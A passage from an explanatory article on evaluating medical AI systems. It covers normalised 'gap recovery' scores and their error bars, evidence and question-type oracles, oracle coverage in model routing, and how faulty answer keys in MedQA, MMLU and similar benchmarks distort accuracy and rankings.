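| Mean gain divided by mean gap | 73% | 71% |

The raw averages differ by only 0.21 points, yet the average gap recoveries differ by 94 percentage points. Two small gaps, on MedXpertQA and JAMA Clinical Challenge, account for most of that difference. The ratio of averages is more stable, but the two HealthBench tests make up 87% of the total gap. The figure of 71% therefore mostly reflects written answers and almost hides the mixed-training model's losses on exam questions. Showing all six results is better than showing either average.

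### The error of a ratio

A small gap also magnifies the uncertainty in a normalised score. Let A be the system's gain over the baseline and B the gap between baseline and oracle, so that R = A / B. The delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line close to the estimate, gives

Var(R) ≈ [Var(A) + R² Var(B) − 2R Cov(A, B)] / B²

Var is the variance, the square of the standard error, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the errors in A and B vary together. These errors are usually somewhat correlated because both differences use the same baseline score. If the errors in the raw scores and the value of R stay the same, halving B doubles the standard error of R.

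NAVER's table of gap recoveries has no margins of error. Suppose, for illustration, that the three raw scores behind each recovery have independent standard errors of half a point. KMed-31B's 82% recovery on HealthBench Hard would then have a 95% interval of about 76% to 87%, its 153% on NEJM AI QA an interval of 39% to 267%, and its 17% on JAMA Clinical Challenge an interval of −109% to 143%.

Even those wide intervals may be too narrow. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports simulations in which delta-method intervals can miss the true value too often when the denominator is close to zero, even with fairly large samples. The user cannot tell from the calculation that this has happened.

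Fieller's method handles small denominators better. It keeps every value r for which A − rB is statistically compatible with zero. *Ratios* (2007) explains that the interval becomes unbounded when the denominator is not significantly different from zero. With the same assumed errors, the gap in the denominator must be larger than about 1.4 points to give a bounded interval, and the gaps on JAMA Clinical Challenge and MedQA are both smaller. Under those errors, the interval for NEJM AI QA runs from 76% to 766%, and the interval for JAMA Clinical Challenge includes every value.

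A third approach, the bootstrap, avoids the assumption of independent errors. The researcher draws a new set of items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and calculates all three scores and R on that set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the R values form the interval. Using the same items for all three scores preserves the correlation between their errors. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* found that this method needs smaller samples than the delta method to reach its stated reliability.

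Xia used 5,000 repetitions but drew groups of questions instead of single questions. Qwen2.5-14B's normalised score with the search program was 0.639 on the 200 Wikipedia questions, with an interval of 0.511 to 0.755. The interval is wide even though the gap was large, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true uncertainty may be even greater, because Xia drew only from the valid groups and so ignored the chance that other groups would have been valid in a new sample.

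### A weaker model with a higher score

If two systems share the same baseline and oracle on one test, normalising can't change their order. Their order can change when each model has its own references, as it does with an evidence oracle. In this invented example, both models answer the same 100 medical questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without evidence | 30 | 60 |
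| Correct with a search tool | 48 | 75 |
| Correct with the right evidence (oracle) | 50 | 90 |
| Normalised score | 18/20 = 90% | 15/30 = 50% |

The weaker model gets the higher normalised score although it answers 27 fewer questions correctly with the search tool. It uses even the right evidence poorly, so its oracle score is easy to match. If both models are instead normalised with random guessing among four options as the baseline and a perfect responder as the oracle, the weaker model scores 31% and the stronger one 67%.

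Xia's results on 500 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles show a smaller reversal. With the search program, Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B (0.400 against 0.378), but its normalised score was lower (0.367 against 0.381). Qwen3-14B also scored higher without evidence (0.274 against 0.186) and gained less from the annotated passages.

The order also reversed when the models received the full text, but this reversal depends on the averaging method. Qwen3-14B again had the higher raw score, 0.560 against 0.549, but when Xia averaged the normalised scores over groups, it had 0.534 and Qwen2.5-14B had 0.610. Applying the formula to the average scores on all 500 questions gives 0.62 for both. Xia recommends using the ratio only within one model, for example to compare two search programs, and that seems the safest use of any score whose oracle changes with the model.

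### An oracle that nobody measured

Sometimes the oracle is an estimate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tests whether AI systems decline to answer questions about images and documents when the evidence is insufficient. Clinical medicine is one of ten subjects in one of the test's two parts, but the test as a whole isn't medical. The score is a correlation coefficient that rewards both correct answers and correct refusals. Its maximum is 1, and refusing at random is expected to score 0. The best system scored 0.344, compared with an estimated human expert oracle of 0.834.

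Madhusudhan and colleagues estimated the human expert score without having any experts take the test. For one part of the benchmark, they took published human scores on the exam behind it and used AI models' results to adjust them for the benchmark's mix of subjects, which gave an accuracy of 78.9% on answerable questions. For the other part, they assumed 90%, based on similar document tests. They also assumed that experts would recognise 98.5% of unanswerable questions and never decline an answerable one.

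The paper's sensitivity check gives a range of 0.789 to 0.873 for the oracle, but it varies only the 78.9% figure. The paper mentions that people make errors on about 10.5% of the unanswerable questions in an older text-only test, and argues that its own unanswerable questions are easier to spot. Putting that error rate into the formula lowers the oracle to about 0.77, below the stated range. The main conclusion still holds, since the best system would be less than halfway from zero to the oracle, but a claim that depended on a difference of a few percentage points would not hold.

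### What to report beside a normalised score

A report should give the raw baseline, system and oracle scores alongside any normalised score. It should also give the number of items, the number of runs, and how many models or answers the researcher chose the oracle from. If the result is an average over groups, the report should include the number of valid groups, the total number of groups and the weighting. It should make unclipped values available even if the main table uses clipped ones, and label an estimated oracle as estimated.

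KMed-31B's gap recovery of 103% on MedQA suggests that the merged model surpassed its specialists, but its lead over the best one is only about half a question on the usual 1,273 test items. Averaged over ten runs, the original Gemma scored 93.08%, the best specialist 94.34% and KMed-31B 94.38%. The whole gap between the original Gemma and the best specialist is about 16 questions.

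## Oracles in use: the right evidence, the complete case, the best of several models

Researchers who use an oracle in medical studies usually report its score beside the system's score, without normalising the system's score against the oracle's. They mostly want to know which part of a system to work on, and the raw scores are often enough for that.

### The right evidence

*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) controlled how many of the documents in the prompt were relevant, to separate failures of search from failures of reading. Their benchmark, MedRGB, has 3,480 questions from MedQA, PubMedQA, the medical parts of MMLU, and BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that experts wrote from biomedical papers.

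For each question, GPT-4o listed some search topics and a search program collected documents on them. Ngo and colleagues counted these documents as relevant, and for irrelevant ones they took documents that the program had found for other questions. In one of their tests the prompt held five documents, at least one of them relevant. The model had to answer a short sub-question about each relevant document and then the main question. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, were:

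| Question set | No documents | 1 of 5 relevant | All 5 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 82.9% | 73.0% | 85.6% |
| PubMedQA | 47.0% | 40.6% | 60.2% |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 88.3% | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| MedQA | 79.2% | 72.2% | 72.6% |

Four more relevant documents added 12.6 points on BioASQ and 19.6 on PubMedQA. On MedQA they added only 0.4 points, or about five questions, and the score stayed below the model's score with no documents, so a normalised score would be invalid. The comparison with the first column isn't quite fair, because that column comes from a simpler prompt without sub-questions. But results were similar with the simpler prompt. Given 20 relevant documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.5% on MedQA when the documents came from a medical library and 80.6% when they came from the web, so a search tool could add at most 1.4 points.

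The difference between the sets makes sense because a PubMedQA question asks what a particular study found, which is hard to work out from general knowledge. The medical library held 23.9 million PubMed articles, probably including many of the abstracts behind the questions. MedQA asks about standard medicine, most of which is covered in a model's training data. Ngo and colleagues also suspect that some models were trained on the questions themselves. The benefit of evidence also depends on the model. On MedQA, the older medical model Meditron-70B rose from 51.7% to 62.9% with 20 web documents, while GPT-4o scored 89.5% without documents and at best 86.9% with them.

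MedRGB is only an approximate evidence oracle because it does not check that its "relevant" documents contain the answer. One question describes an emaciated 17-year-old gymnast whose periods have stopped. The likely cause is hypogonadotropic hypogonadism, in which the brain stops sending the hormonal signals that drive the ovaries. In one version, the two "relevant" documents were about obesity and thyroid failure, and the model chose hypothyroidism. Better documents might have led it to the right answer, so evidence could help somewhat more on MedQA than these scores suggest.

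The choice of baseline also affects how much relevant evidence appears to help. In another MedRGB test, the model could reply that it had insufficient information. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.6% on the BioASQ questions with five relevant documents and 9.4% with five irrelevant ones. Most of this 72-point difference came from the model declining fewer questions when the documents were relevant. With irrelevant documents it declined 90% of the questions, whereas with no documents and no option to decline it had scored 82.9%.

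An evidence oracle helps a developer decide whether to pay for a better search tool or a better model. GPT-4o-mini's scores on MedQA strongly suggest that a better model would help more. A clinic couldn't obtain the oracle's score, though, because choosing the passages that support the answer requires already knowing it.

### When the oracle supplies the type of question

The word "oracle" can also refer to a much smaller piece of information. In *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), it is the true type of each question. The benchmark asks 400 questions about 43 patients from a research database of de-identified hospital records. Stinard's system turns each patient's notes into a network of facts, each labelled as present, absent, family history and so on. It then fetches facts according to the type of question. A question about what changed between two admissions needs a comparison of both stays,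 while a question about current illnesses needs only the latest facts.

In normal use, a simple program assigns each question a type based on keywords such as "currently". In the oracle condition, the system uses the benchmark's type labels instead. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46.2% without question types, 60.2% with the keyword program and 68.5% with the oracle. The keyword program achieved 14.0 points of the oracle's 22.3-point gain, or 63%, and a perfect classifier would apparently add another 8.3 points.

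Much of that remaining gain is doubtful. About five of the 8.3 points come from the 30 questions about changes between admissions, on which Opus 4.6 scored 30.0% with the keyword program and 96.7% with the oracle. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited reference answers to questions of this type and found none fully correct. Without the change questions and eight other faulty items, the scores are 62.4% and 66.0%, a gap of 3.6 points. Knowing the question type doesn't always help, either. The keyword program misclassified all 50 questions about past illnesses, but Opus 4.6 scored 60% on them with both the program and the oracle.

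One model, Qwen 3.5, scored 1.2 points lower with the oracle than with the keyword program. Stinard had switched off its step-by-step reasoning because a software fault sent the model into endless loops. With the oracle, it gained 16 points on questions about past illnesses but lost 10 on questions about current illnesses and 15 on conditional questions, such as those about treatment that depends on a test result. Stinard hypothesises that the oracle retrieval removes older facts from the prompt when a question concerns the present, and that Qwen needs those facts when it can't reason at length.

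That could explain the loss on current illnesses but not the loss on conditional questions, for which the system retrieves facts the same way whether it uses the keyword program or the oracle. Chance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The overall loss is about five questions out of 400, and Stinard reports that another model on the same software varied by up to 10 points between runs. The scores are also uncertain because they came from a word-matching program that agreed with a physician only 54% of the time.

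### Finding the weak step

An oracle is most useful when a task has steps that a researcher can replace one at a time. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) does this with MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which annotators inserted errors. Of the 925 test notes, 475 contain one error each, such as a wrong diagnosis. The model must decide whether a note contains an error, find the faulty sentence and rewrite it.

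GPT-4.1, with ten similar examples in its prompt, handled the second step correctly on 70.4% of all the notes. Ahmed and colleagues then ran it on only the 475 notes that contained an error, so it no longer had to decide whether anything was wrong, and it found the right sentence in 78.9% of them. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first also covers 450 notes with no error, where the right response is to point to no sentence.

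A fairer comparison adds up the paper's results for each type of error. GPT-4.1 originally flagged 319 of the 475 faulty notes and found the right sentence in 296. When it was told that every note had an error, it found the sentence in 375. The true gain is therefore 79 notes, or 16.6 percentage points. The model's main weakness was detecting that a note contained an error at all, since 156 of its 179 original failures were faulty notes that it passed as correct.

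In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which sentence was wrong and asked only for the correction. Its score, an average of three measures of similarity to the reference correction, rose from 0.671 to 0.722. The small rise suggests that rewriting is difficult even when the model is told which sentence to correct. The rise also understates the effect of missed errors, because the original score covers only notes for which the model offered a correction and so leaves out those it wrongly passed as correct.

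Two doctors who worked on part of the test scored 0.453 and 0.712 for their corrections. GPT-4.1's 0.722 does not show that it corrects notes better than both, because it was given the location of the faulty sentence and the doctors were not. A hospital would not have this information either, since it would be using the program to find the mistakes in its records.

### The complete case

An exam question gives the model all the facts about the patient at once. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt MedQA so that the model has to ask for most of them. The model first sees only the question, the options and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second program plays the patient. In one version, it splits the full record into single facts and replies with those that answer the model's question. At each turn, the model decides whether it has enough information to pick an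 option or needs to ask another question.

The same model also answers the questions without any conversation, in three conditions. In the first, it sees the full record, as in the ordinary MedQA test, and its score is the oracle. In the second, it sees only the opening facts, and its score is a baseline. In the third, it sees the question and options but nothing about the patient, which shows how well it can score from the options alone.

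Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models. The models never asked questions unless the prompt explicitly invited them to. When it did, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered from the same opening facts without asking questions. The normalised score for this version would be negative, even though the model could obtain every fact in the record by asking.

Much of the problem was deciding when to stop asking questions. Li and colleagues had the models rate their own confidence before each turn, explain the rating and repeat it several times so the program could average the ratings. Methods of this kind improved accuracy by 22.3%, which left a gap of 10.3% to their accuracy with the full record. Filtering out irrelevant facts or reorganising the conversation also improved performance. Some of the gap therefore comes from how the facts are presented to the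 model, so better questions alone would not close it.

Later work has kept this design. *ALFA* (2025) used it to test models trained to ask better clinical questions. Only the part that writes the questions changes, while the same small Llama model decides when to stop asking and which option to choose. A difference in accuracy then reflects the questions and not a stronger final diagnosis. Newer models still have the problem, as the *Hx2Dx* results showed. Microsoft's test of step-by-step diagnosis adds a price for each investigation, so a model can't simply order everything.

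A developer can compare the two scores to decide whether to work on the model's interviewing or its diagnosis. Better questions won't fix a model that does poorly even with the full record. If a model does well with the record but badly in conversation, more medical training is probably the wrong fix.

Li and colleagues call the full-record score "unrealistic in practice". Nobody has the complete case when a patient walks in. The record in MediQ is also unusually helpful, because an exam writer who knew the answer chose what to put in it. Real patients forget things or describe them badly, and some facts become known only after a scan or a blood test.

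Real records have the opposite problem of containing too much. Opus 4.6 scored 59.2% when Stinard gave it all of a patient's notes and 68.5% when it was given facts selected by oracle retrieval. On questions about current illnesses, the scores were 18% and 70%. The word-matching program gives higher scores to the style of answer that Stinard's system produces, so the real difference is probably smaller, but a complete record doesn't guarantee the best score.

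### The best of several models

A perfect selector gets a question right if any of its candidates is right. Its score is called oracle coverage. A real router will sometimes choose a wrong answer when a right one was available, and the share of all questions on which this happens is its regret. The two quantities give the router's accuracy:

accuracy = coverage − regret

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Candidate-Expanding Routing with Permutation-Stabilized Experts for Mixed-Format Medical VQA*, measured both on 1,403 multiple-choice questions about medical images. Their first router chose between two candidate answers. One came from searching a memory of past questions for similar ones and matching their answers to the current options. The other was the first choice of a model that can read images. They then added that model's second choice as a third candidate.

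| Candidates | Coverage | Router's accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and image model's first choice | 90.31% | 88.95% | 1.36 points |
| The same, plus image model's second choice | 96.15% | 91.73% | 4.42 points |

Adding the third candidate put the right answer among the router's options on 82 more questions. The router corrected 56 of its earlier mistakes but made 17 new ones, for a net gain of 39 questions. A slightly different final version reached 92.23%, with a regret of 3.92 points, or 55 questions. When that version picked the image model's second choice, it was right only 52% of the time. These were hard questions on which the other candidates often disagreed.

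Measured by gap recovery, the better router looks worse. With the image model's score alone, 81.25%, as the baseline, the first router recovered 7.70 of 9.06 points, or 85%, and the better router recovered 10.48 of 14.90, or 70%. The percentage fell because coverage rose more than the router's accuracy did. If all five options were candidates, coverage would be 100% and the oracle would answer every question correctly.

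Nguyen and Pham had inspected these 1,403 questions during development, so accuracy on new questions may be lower. The final router also scored 88.95% without the images, which means much of its success came from the text.

A pool with low coverage needs a new model, and one with high regret needs a better router, provided that something in the question or the answers shows which candidate to trust.

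### Coverage without knowledge

Text questions produce high coverage too. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Routing with Generated Data*, tested routers on two pools of six models, one of large models and one of small ones. MedMCQA was one of their four benchmarks. Wizwand's *LLM Routing on MedMCQA*, an online listing of benchmark results, gives these scores for routers that pick a single model per question:

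| Pool | Best single model | Best router | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models | 92.7% | 84.8% | 96.3% |
| Six small models | 71.0% | 69.2% | 91.2% |

The routers did worse than the best single model in both pools. In the large pool, sending every question to that model would have scored 7.9 points higher. Gap recovery there is −219%, mainly because the gap between the best model and the perfect selector is only 3.6 points. The small pool looks more promising, with a gap of 20 points. Oddly, the small pool's perfect selector scores within about five points of the large pool's, even though the best models are almost 22 points apart.

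Guessing can produce this pattern, as in Chen's example of ten models that are each right 10% of the time. If n programs pick independently and at random among m options, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

| Random guessers | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 58% | 27% |
| 6 | 98% | 82% | 47% |
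| 12 | >99% | 97% | 72% |

On four-option questions, a perfect selector would score 82% with six random guessers and 97% with twelve, slightly more than it achieved with six large models. A router choosing among the guessers would score only 25% on average.

The same calculation can test the MedMCQA results. The best small model missed 29.0% of the questions. If the other five models had guessed blindly on those, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of them. Coverage would then have been 71.0 + 0.76 × 29.0, or about 93%, more than the real pool's 91.2%. For the large pool, the calculation gives 98%, compared with actual coverage of 96.3%.

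The perfect selector's scores are therefore not evidence that the weaker models know things the best model doesn't. The weaker models may well know such things, since real models often make the same mistakes, which lowers coverage. To find out, a researcher could ask the questions again with the options reordered and check whether the same models were right on the same questions.

Guessing matters less when the answers are free text, but mixed question sets still contain many multiple-choice questions. In *MedRouter*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six small medical models on eight benchmarks with 19,034 questions. Choosing the best model for each benchmark gave an average accuracy of 43.6%, and a perfect selector for each question reached 64.3%. Cao and colleagues describe the 20.7-point difference as a sign that the models' strengths complement one another, but some of it must be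 luck. On MedXpertQA's text questions, which have about ten options, the best of the six models scored only 15.4%, while at least one of six random guessers would be right on 47% of the questions.

MedRouter scored 45.9% with one general model writing the final answers and 46.1% with another, recovering 11% and 12% of the gap. The router selects one or more of the medical models, and the general model reads their replies and writes its own answer. The general model was right on 332 questions that all six medical models got wrong, so the perfect selector's score is not an upper limit for MedRouter. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the general model combining useful parts of wrong replies, but that model wasn't in the selector's pool and may already have known some of the answers.

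A clinic has no answer key for tomorrow's patients, so it can't run a perfect selector. It may also lack the marked questions needed to train an ordinary router. Niu and colleagues studied this situation by training routers on questions and answers written by another model. When a small model wrote them, two standard routers choosing from the pool of small models averaged 40.7% and 41.0% across the four benchmarks. A majority vote of three randomly picked models gave 41.6%.

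## The answer key as an imperfect oracle

Accuracy measures agreement with the answer key, which is the same as medical correctness only if the key is right. Even the perfect responder repeats any errors in its key. Doctors and researchers who have checked keys have found fault with anything from a few per cent of the items to more than half.

### Five kinds of faulty item

Some keys are wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes questions that medical students rejected while checking items from several benchmarks. One asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The keyed answer is the ninth, although the fifth controls chewing and is among the options.

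Other keys were right when written but are now out of date. Suppose an item from 2018 asks when a woman at average risk of breast cancer should start routine mammograms. The keyed answer would be 50, in line with the US Preventive Services Task Force's advice at the time. The task force lowered the age to 40 in 2024, so a model that gives the current advice would be marked wrong.

Items can also lose essential content when they are copied from an exam into a dataset. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that nobody can answer without an electrocardiogram, which the dataset doesn't include. In a MedMCQA question about the right blade angle for cleaning teeth, the four options are only "A", "B", "C" and "D".

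Sometimes two options are defensible. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, show an emergency care question whose keyed answer is to check the pulse. All twelve models in their main comparison instead chose to assess the patient and call for help.

In other cases the stem doesn't determine an answer. One MedMCQA item reads "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than" and offers four heights between 135 and 150 cm. It probably refers to a short-statured woman in her first pregnancy, but textbooks differ on the cut-off. Warner and colleagues' physician couldn't work out what the question meant.

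A faulty item is often hard to tell from a difficult one. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered each of 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. When the clinicians disagreed with the key too, the question might have been hard, the key might have been wrong, or the clinicians might have been following British practice on an American question.

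### How many items are faulty

Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports a check of all 1,273 MedQA test questions, done to interpret the score of its Med-Gemini model. At least three of 18 primary care physicians in the United States examined each question. Each doctor first answered without seeing the key, could choose several options, and noted whether any information was missing. The doctor then saw the keyed answer and could revise their own. Google counted a label error if the doctor's final answer left out the keyed option, and an ambiguous item if it included more than one option.

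To combine these opinions, Google repeatedly drew three ratings per question at random. When it required all three to agree, it counted 3.8% of questions as lacking important information, 2.9% as having a label error and 0.7% as ambiguous, about 7% in total. When two of the three were enough, it discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

The true figure is hard to determine, because the doctors' answers overlapped by only about 50% before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some doctors had probably recognised a better answer, but others may have deferred to the key, which would make 2.9% too low. The figure could also be too high, because some of the doctors' objections may have been mistakes. They were generalists answering questions from many specialties in about four minutes each, without instructions to look anything up.

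In the best-known audit of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions, and in about a third of them the key was wrong. Many of these questions were easy, such as identifying the description of a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect the mistakes arose when someone converted a textbook's questions into data.

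An estimated 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology isn't one of the six subjects that medical papers usually report, and none of those six is among the 11 subjects that Gema and colleagues list as having errors in more than 10% of questions. The usual medical MMLU score is therefore probably much more reliable than the virology result suggests.

Answer keys produced with the help of software can be much less accurate than exam keys. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. An auditing program based on a language model reviewed each of the 1,047 test items five times, and flagged the key as suspicious in at least four of the five reviews for 279 items (26.6%). Some keys relied on misread notes and others on faulty calculations. For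 items with no valid answer, the paper suggests keeping the question and changing the key to "N/A", so that a model earns the mark by recognising the problem.

Physicians agreed with the program in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because seven out of seven is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 60%.

Stinard audited 120 items from *ClinicalBench*, the set of questions about hospital records, and found 56% of the automatically generated reference answers defective. A later check found eight items in which the reference answer attributed to the patient a disease that the notes listed under family history.

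### Questions that every model missed

Another way to look for bad keys is to start with the questions that no model gets right. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, and all twelve missed the same 107 (3.5%). Of these, 48 came from MedMCQA, 42 from PubMedQA, 12 from MedQA and 5 from MedBullets.

On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer other than the key's. Coincidence can't explain this, because if the models had guessed independently among the wrong options, eight or more would have agreed on only about 20 of these questions, mostly in PubMedQA, which has just two wrong options per question.

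Nananukul and Kejriwal inspected the questions and found three recurring problems. Some MedMCQA options contained garbled text, in one case in the keyed answer. In other questions, the most natural reading supported the models' answer, not the key. In PubMedQA, several keys depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One question was whether counting antral follicles (small follicles in the ovary) predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level. All twelve models answered "yes", but the key is "maybe".

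No clinician ruled on the 107 questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal say only that they deserve review. The models learned from overlapping material on the web and could all have picked up the same mistake. The researchers did have Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that wasn't among the twelve, check the keys without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Opus had questioned. Objections to 65 of the 107 keys survived:

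| Verdict | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | 18 |
| Outdated key | 1 |
| Another option equally defensible | 22 |
| Ambiguous or otherwise flawed | 24 |
| No surviving objection | 42 |

Opus 5.5 questioned none of the keys in a random sample of 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, so it wasn't objecting indiscriminately. This is an improvement on 2024, when Gema and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus detected up to 84% of faulty MMLU items but also flagged many correct ones. Opus 5.5 may still share the other models' mistakes, since the 42 questions without a surviving objection show that all twelve models can be wrong together.

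### What a faulty key does to a score

Let e be the share of items with a faulty key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the chance that its answer matches the key on a faulty item. Out of N items, the model earns (1 − e)N × a marks on the sound ones and eN × m on the faulty ones. Dividing the total by N gives

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

If 5% of the items are faulty, this becomes 0.95a + 0.05m. On MedQA's 1,273 test items, 5% is about 64 questions. Four invented test-takers would score as follows:

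| Test-taker | Accuracy on sound items (a) | Matches with faulty keys (m) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless doctor | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Flawless doctor who matches a quarter of the faulty keys by luck | 100% | 25% | 96.3% |
| Strong model that hasn't learned the key | 97% | 10% | 92.7% |
| Slightly weaker model that has learned most of the key | 96% | 90% | 95.7% |

The last model gets about 48 sound questions wrong and still scores 0.7 points higher than the doctor in the first row. If it had learned every faulty key, it would outscore that doctor with any accuracy above 94.7% on the sound questions. It also scores three points higher than the better model in the third row.

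A model can match a faulty key without having memorised the question. It may have learned the same outdated advice from old textbooks, or guessed the keyed answer when an image was missing. If 5% of the items are faulty, no model can score above 95% without matching some of the faulty keys. A score of 96.5%, roughly the best on MedQA, would require matching at least 30% of them.

Med-Gemini seems to have matched the key far more often than that. It scored 91.1% on all of MedQA and 91.8% after Google removed the 6.7% of questions that the doctors had unanimously faulted for missing information or label errors. If m is its score on the removed questions, then 0.911 = 0.933 × 0.918 + 0.067m, so m is about 81%. Many of those questions may have been answerable without the missing information, and the doctors may have been wrong about some of them and the key right. Google had also trained Med-Gemini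 on about 10,000 MedQA training questions, which come from the same question banks and could have taught it their patterns. Removing the faulty questions eliminated only a small part of the model's apparent errors.

The effect on rankings is clearer in MMLU's virology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with 60% on the full set, and Llama 3.1 405B came 16th with 57%. On the sound questions alone, which were only 43 of the 100 checked, Llama scored 93% and tied for first, while Claude scored 91% and tied for fifth. The formula implies that Claude matched about 37% of the faulty keys and Llama about 30%, which is why Claude ranked higher on the full set. The corrected ranking is fragile too, because one question separates 93% from 91%.

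The formula can also expose mistakes in an audit. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality questions but 43% on those without errors. For both figures to be right, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, even if GPT-4 matched the key on every faulty one. A problem with reading or marking GPT-4's answers is much more likely.

Near the top of a leaderboard, small differences in m, the share of faulty keys a model matches, can change the order. If 5% of items have faulty keys, a model that matches ten percentage points more of those keys than another gains half a percentage point overall, which is most of the gap between the first and ninth models on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard.

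Errors in the answer key are less likely to reverse larger differences between models' scores. Opus 5.5's audit also covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and objections to 60 of those keys survived. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questionable items, every model's score rose by two to three points, but the only change in their order was that one tie broke. Questions that every model misses can't affect a ranking, because they lower all the scores equally.

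### Alternatives to a single fixed key

One alternative is to accept that experts disagree and give partial credit. Medical schools do this with script concordance tests. Each question describes an uncertain case, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new fact. The test-taker says how the fact changes the suggestion, usually on a scale from −2 (much less likely or appropriate) to +2 (much more). A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the credit for each answer is

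credit = (panel members who chose the answer) / (panel members who chose the most popular answer)

Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient recently took a long flight. Of 15 experts, nine answer +1, four answer +2 and two answer 0. An answer of +1 earns a full mark, +2 earns 0.44 and 0 earns 0.22. The panel's average on this question is 0.75. To get full marks on the whole test, an expert would have to choose the most popular answer every time, which few would do. A researcher who normalises such scores must therefore decide whether to use 100% or the experts' average as the oracle.

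The test rewards agreement with the expert panel, whether or not the panel is right. If none of the experts has heard about a new trial, a model that applies the trial's findings may earn no credit. A test-taker can also earn partial credit by avoiding the ends of the scale, without thinking much about the case.

A cheaper option is to have a model write the labels and clinicians check a sample. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for summaries of medical documents in *CARE*. The CARE system highlights summary sentences that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. GPT-5 labelled which sentences were actually unsupported or missing, and the paper calls these oracle labels. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, then scored the sentences, and the researchers used the oracle labels to set the score thresholds for highlighting.

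Two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents. Agreement on omissions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was:

| Type of document | GPT-5 and clinicians | The two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Conversations between doctor and patient | 0.66 | 0.72 |

GPT-5 came close to matching a second clinician, though the clinicians often disagreed about what a summary should include. GPT-5 and the clinicians all agreed less about which individual sentences were unsupported.

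With thresholds set this way, CARE is designed to have at most a 15% chance of leaving any unsupported sentence in a summary unhighlighted. This guarantee applies only to errors that GPT-5 labelled. If GPT-5 overlooked an invented drug dose, the dose would not count as an error, and GPT-5-mini could easily overlook it too, since the two models come from the same family. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say a hospital could use clinicians' labels instead. When they compared CARE with clinicians, it highlighted 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported.

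Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, let models write the whole exam. In their benchmark, MedEvalArena, six models from different companies each write difficult five-option questions with a keyed answer. All six then judge every question, including their own. A question is accepted if at least four judges consider it logically valid and at least four rate its medical accuracy at 3 or more out of 5. Once each model has 50 accepted questions, all six take the resulting 300-question exam. The researchers can repeat this whenever they want new questions.

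The judges accepted 94.8% of the questions GPT-5.1 wrote but only 46.0% of DeepSeek V3.2's. The models differed less in answering questions. Their exam scores ranged from 85.7% to 91.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Five physicians answered a sample of 90 questions and flagged 17 as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, who could consult the medical search tool OpenEvidence, agreed with the answer key on all 17. That is reassuring, but it rests on one person's judgment, and when two physicians answered the same question, they agreed only 68% of the time.

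The main objection is that the models being tested also decide which questions are valid. A sound question that most of them misunderstand is likely to fail the vote, and the physicians never systematically reviewed the rejected questions. The accepted questions show signs of this bias. Four of the six models were significantly more likely, by 17 to 33 percentage points, to give a question the top accuracy rating if they had answered it correctly. On the 79 questions that all six models gave the top rating, they averaged 98.3%, compared with about 88% on the full exam. A stricter vote might remove more faulty questions, but it would also remove many of the hard ones.

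## Scoring free-text answers with rubrics and judge models

A short program can mark a multiple-choice item but not several paragraphs of advice to a patient. Developers usually score written replies with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a judge model that checks which criteria the reply meets.

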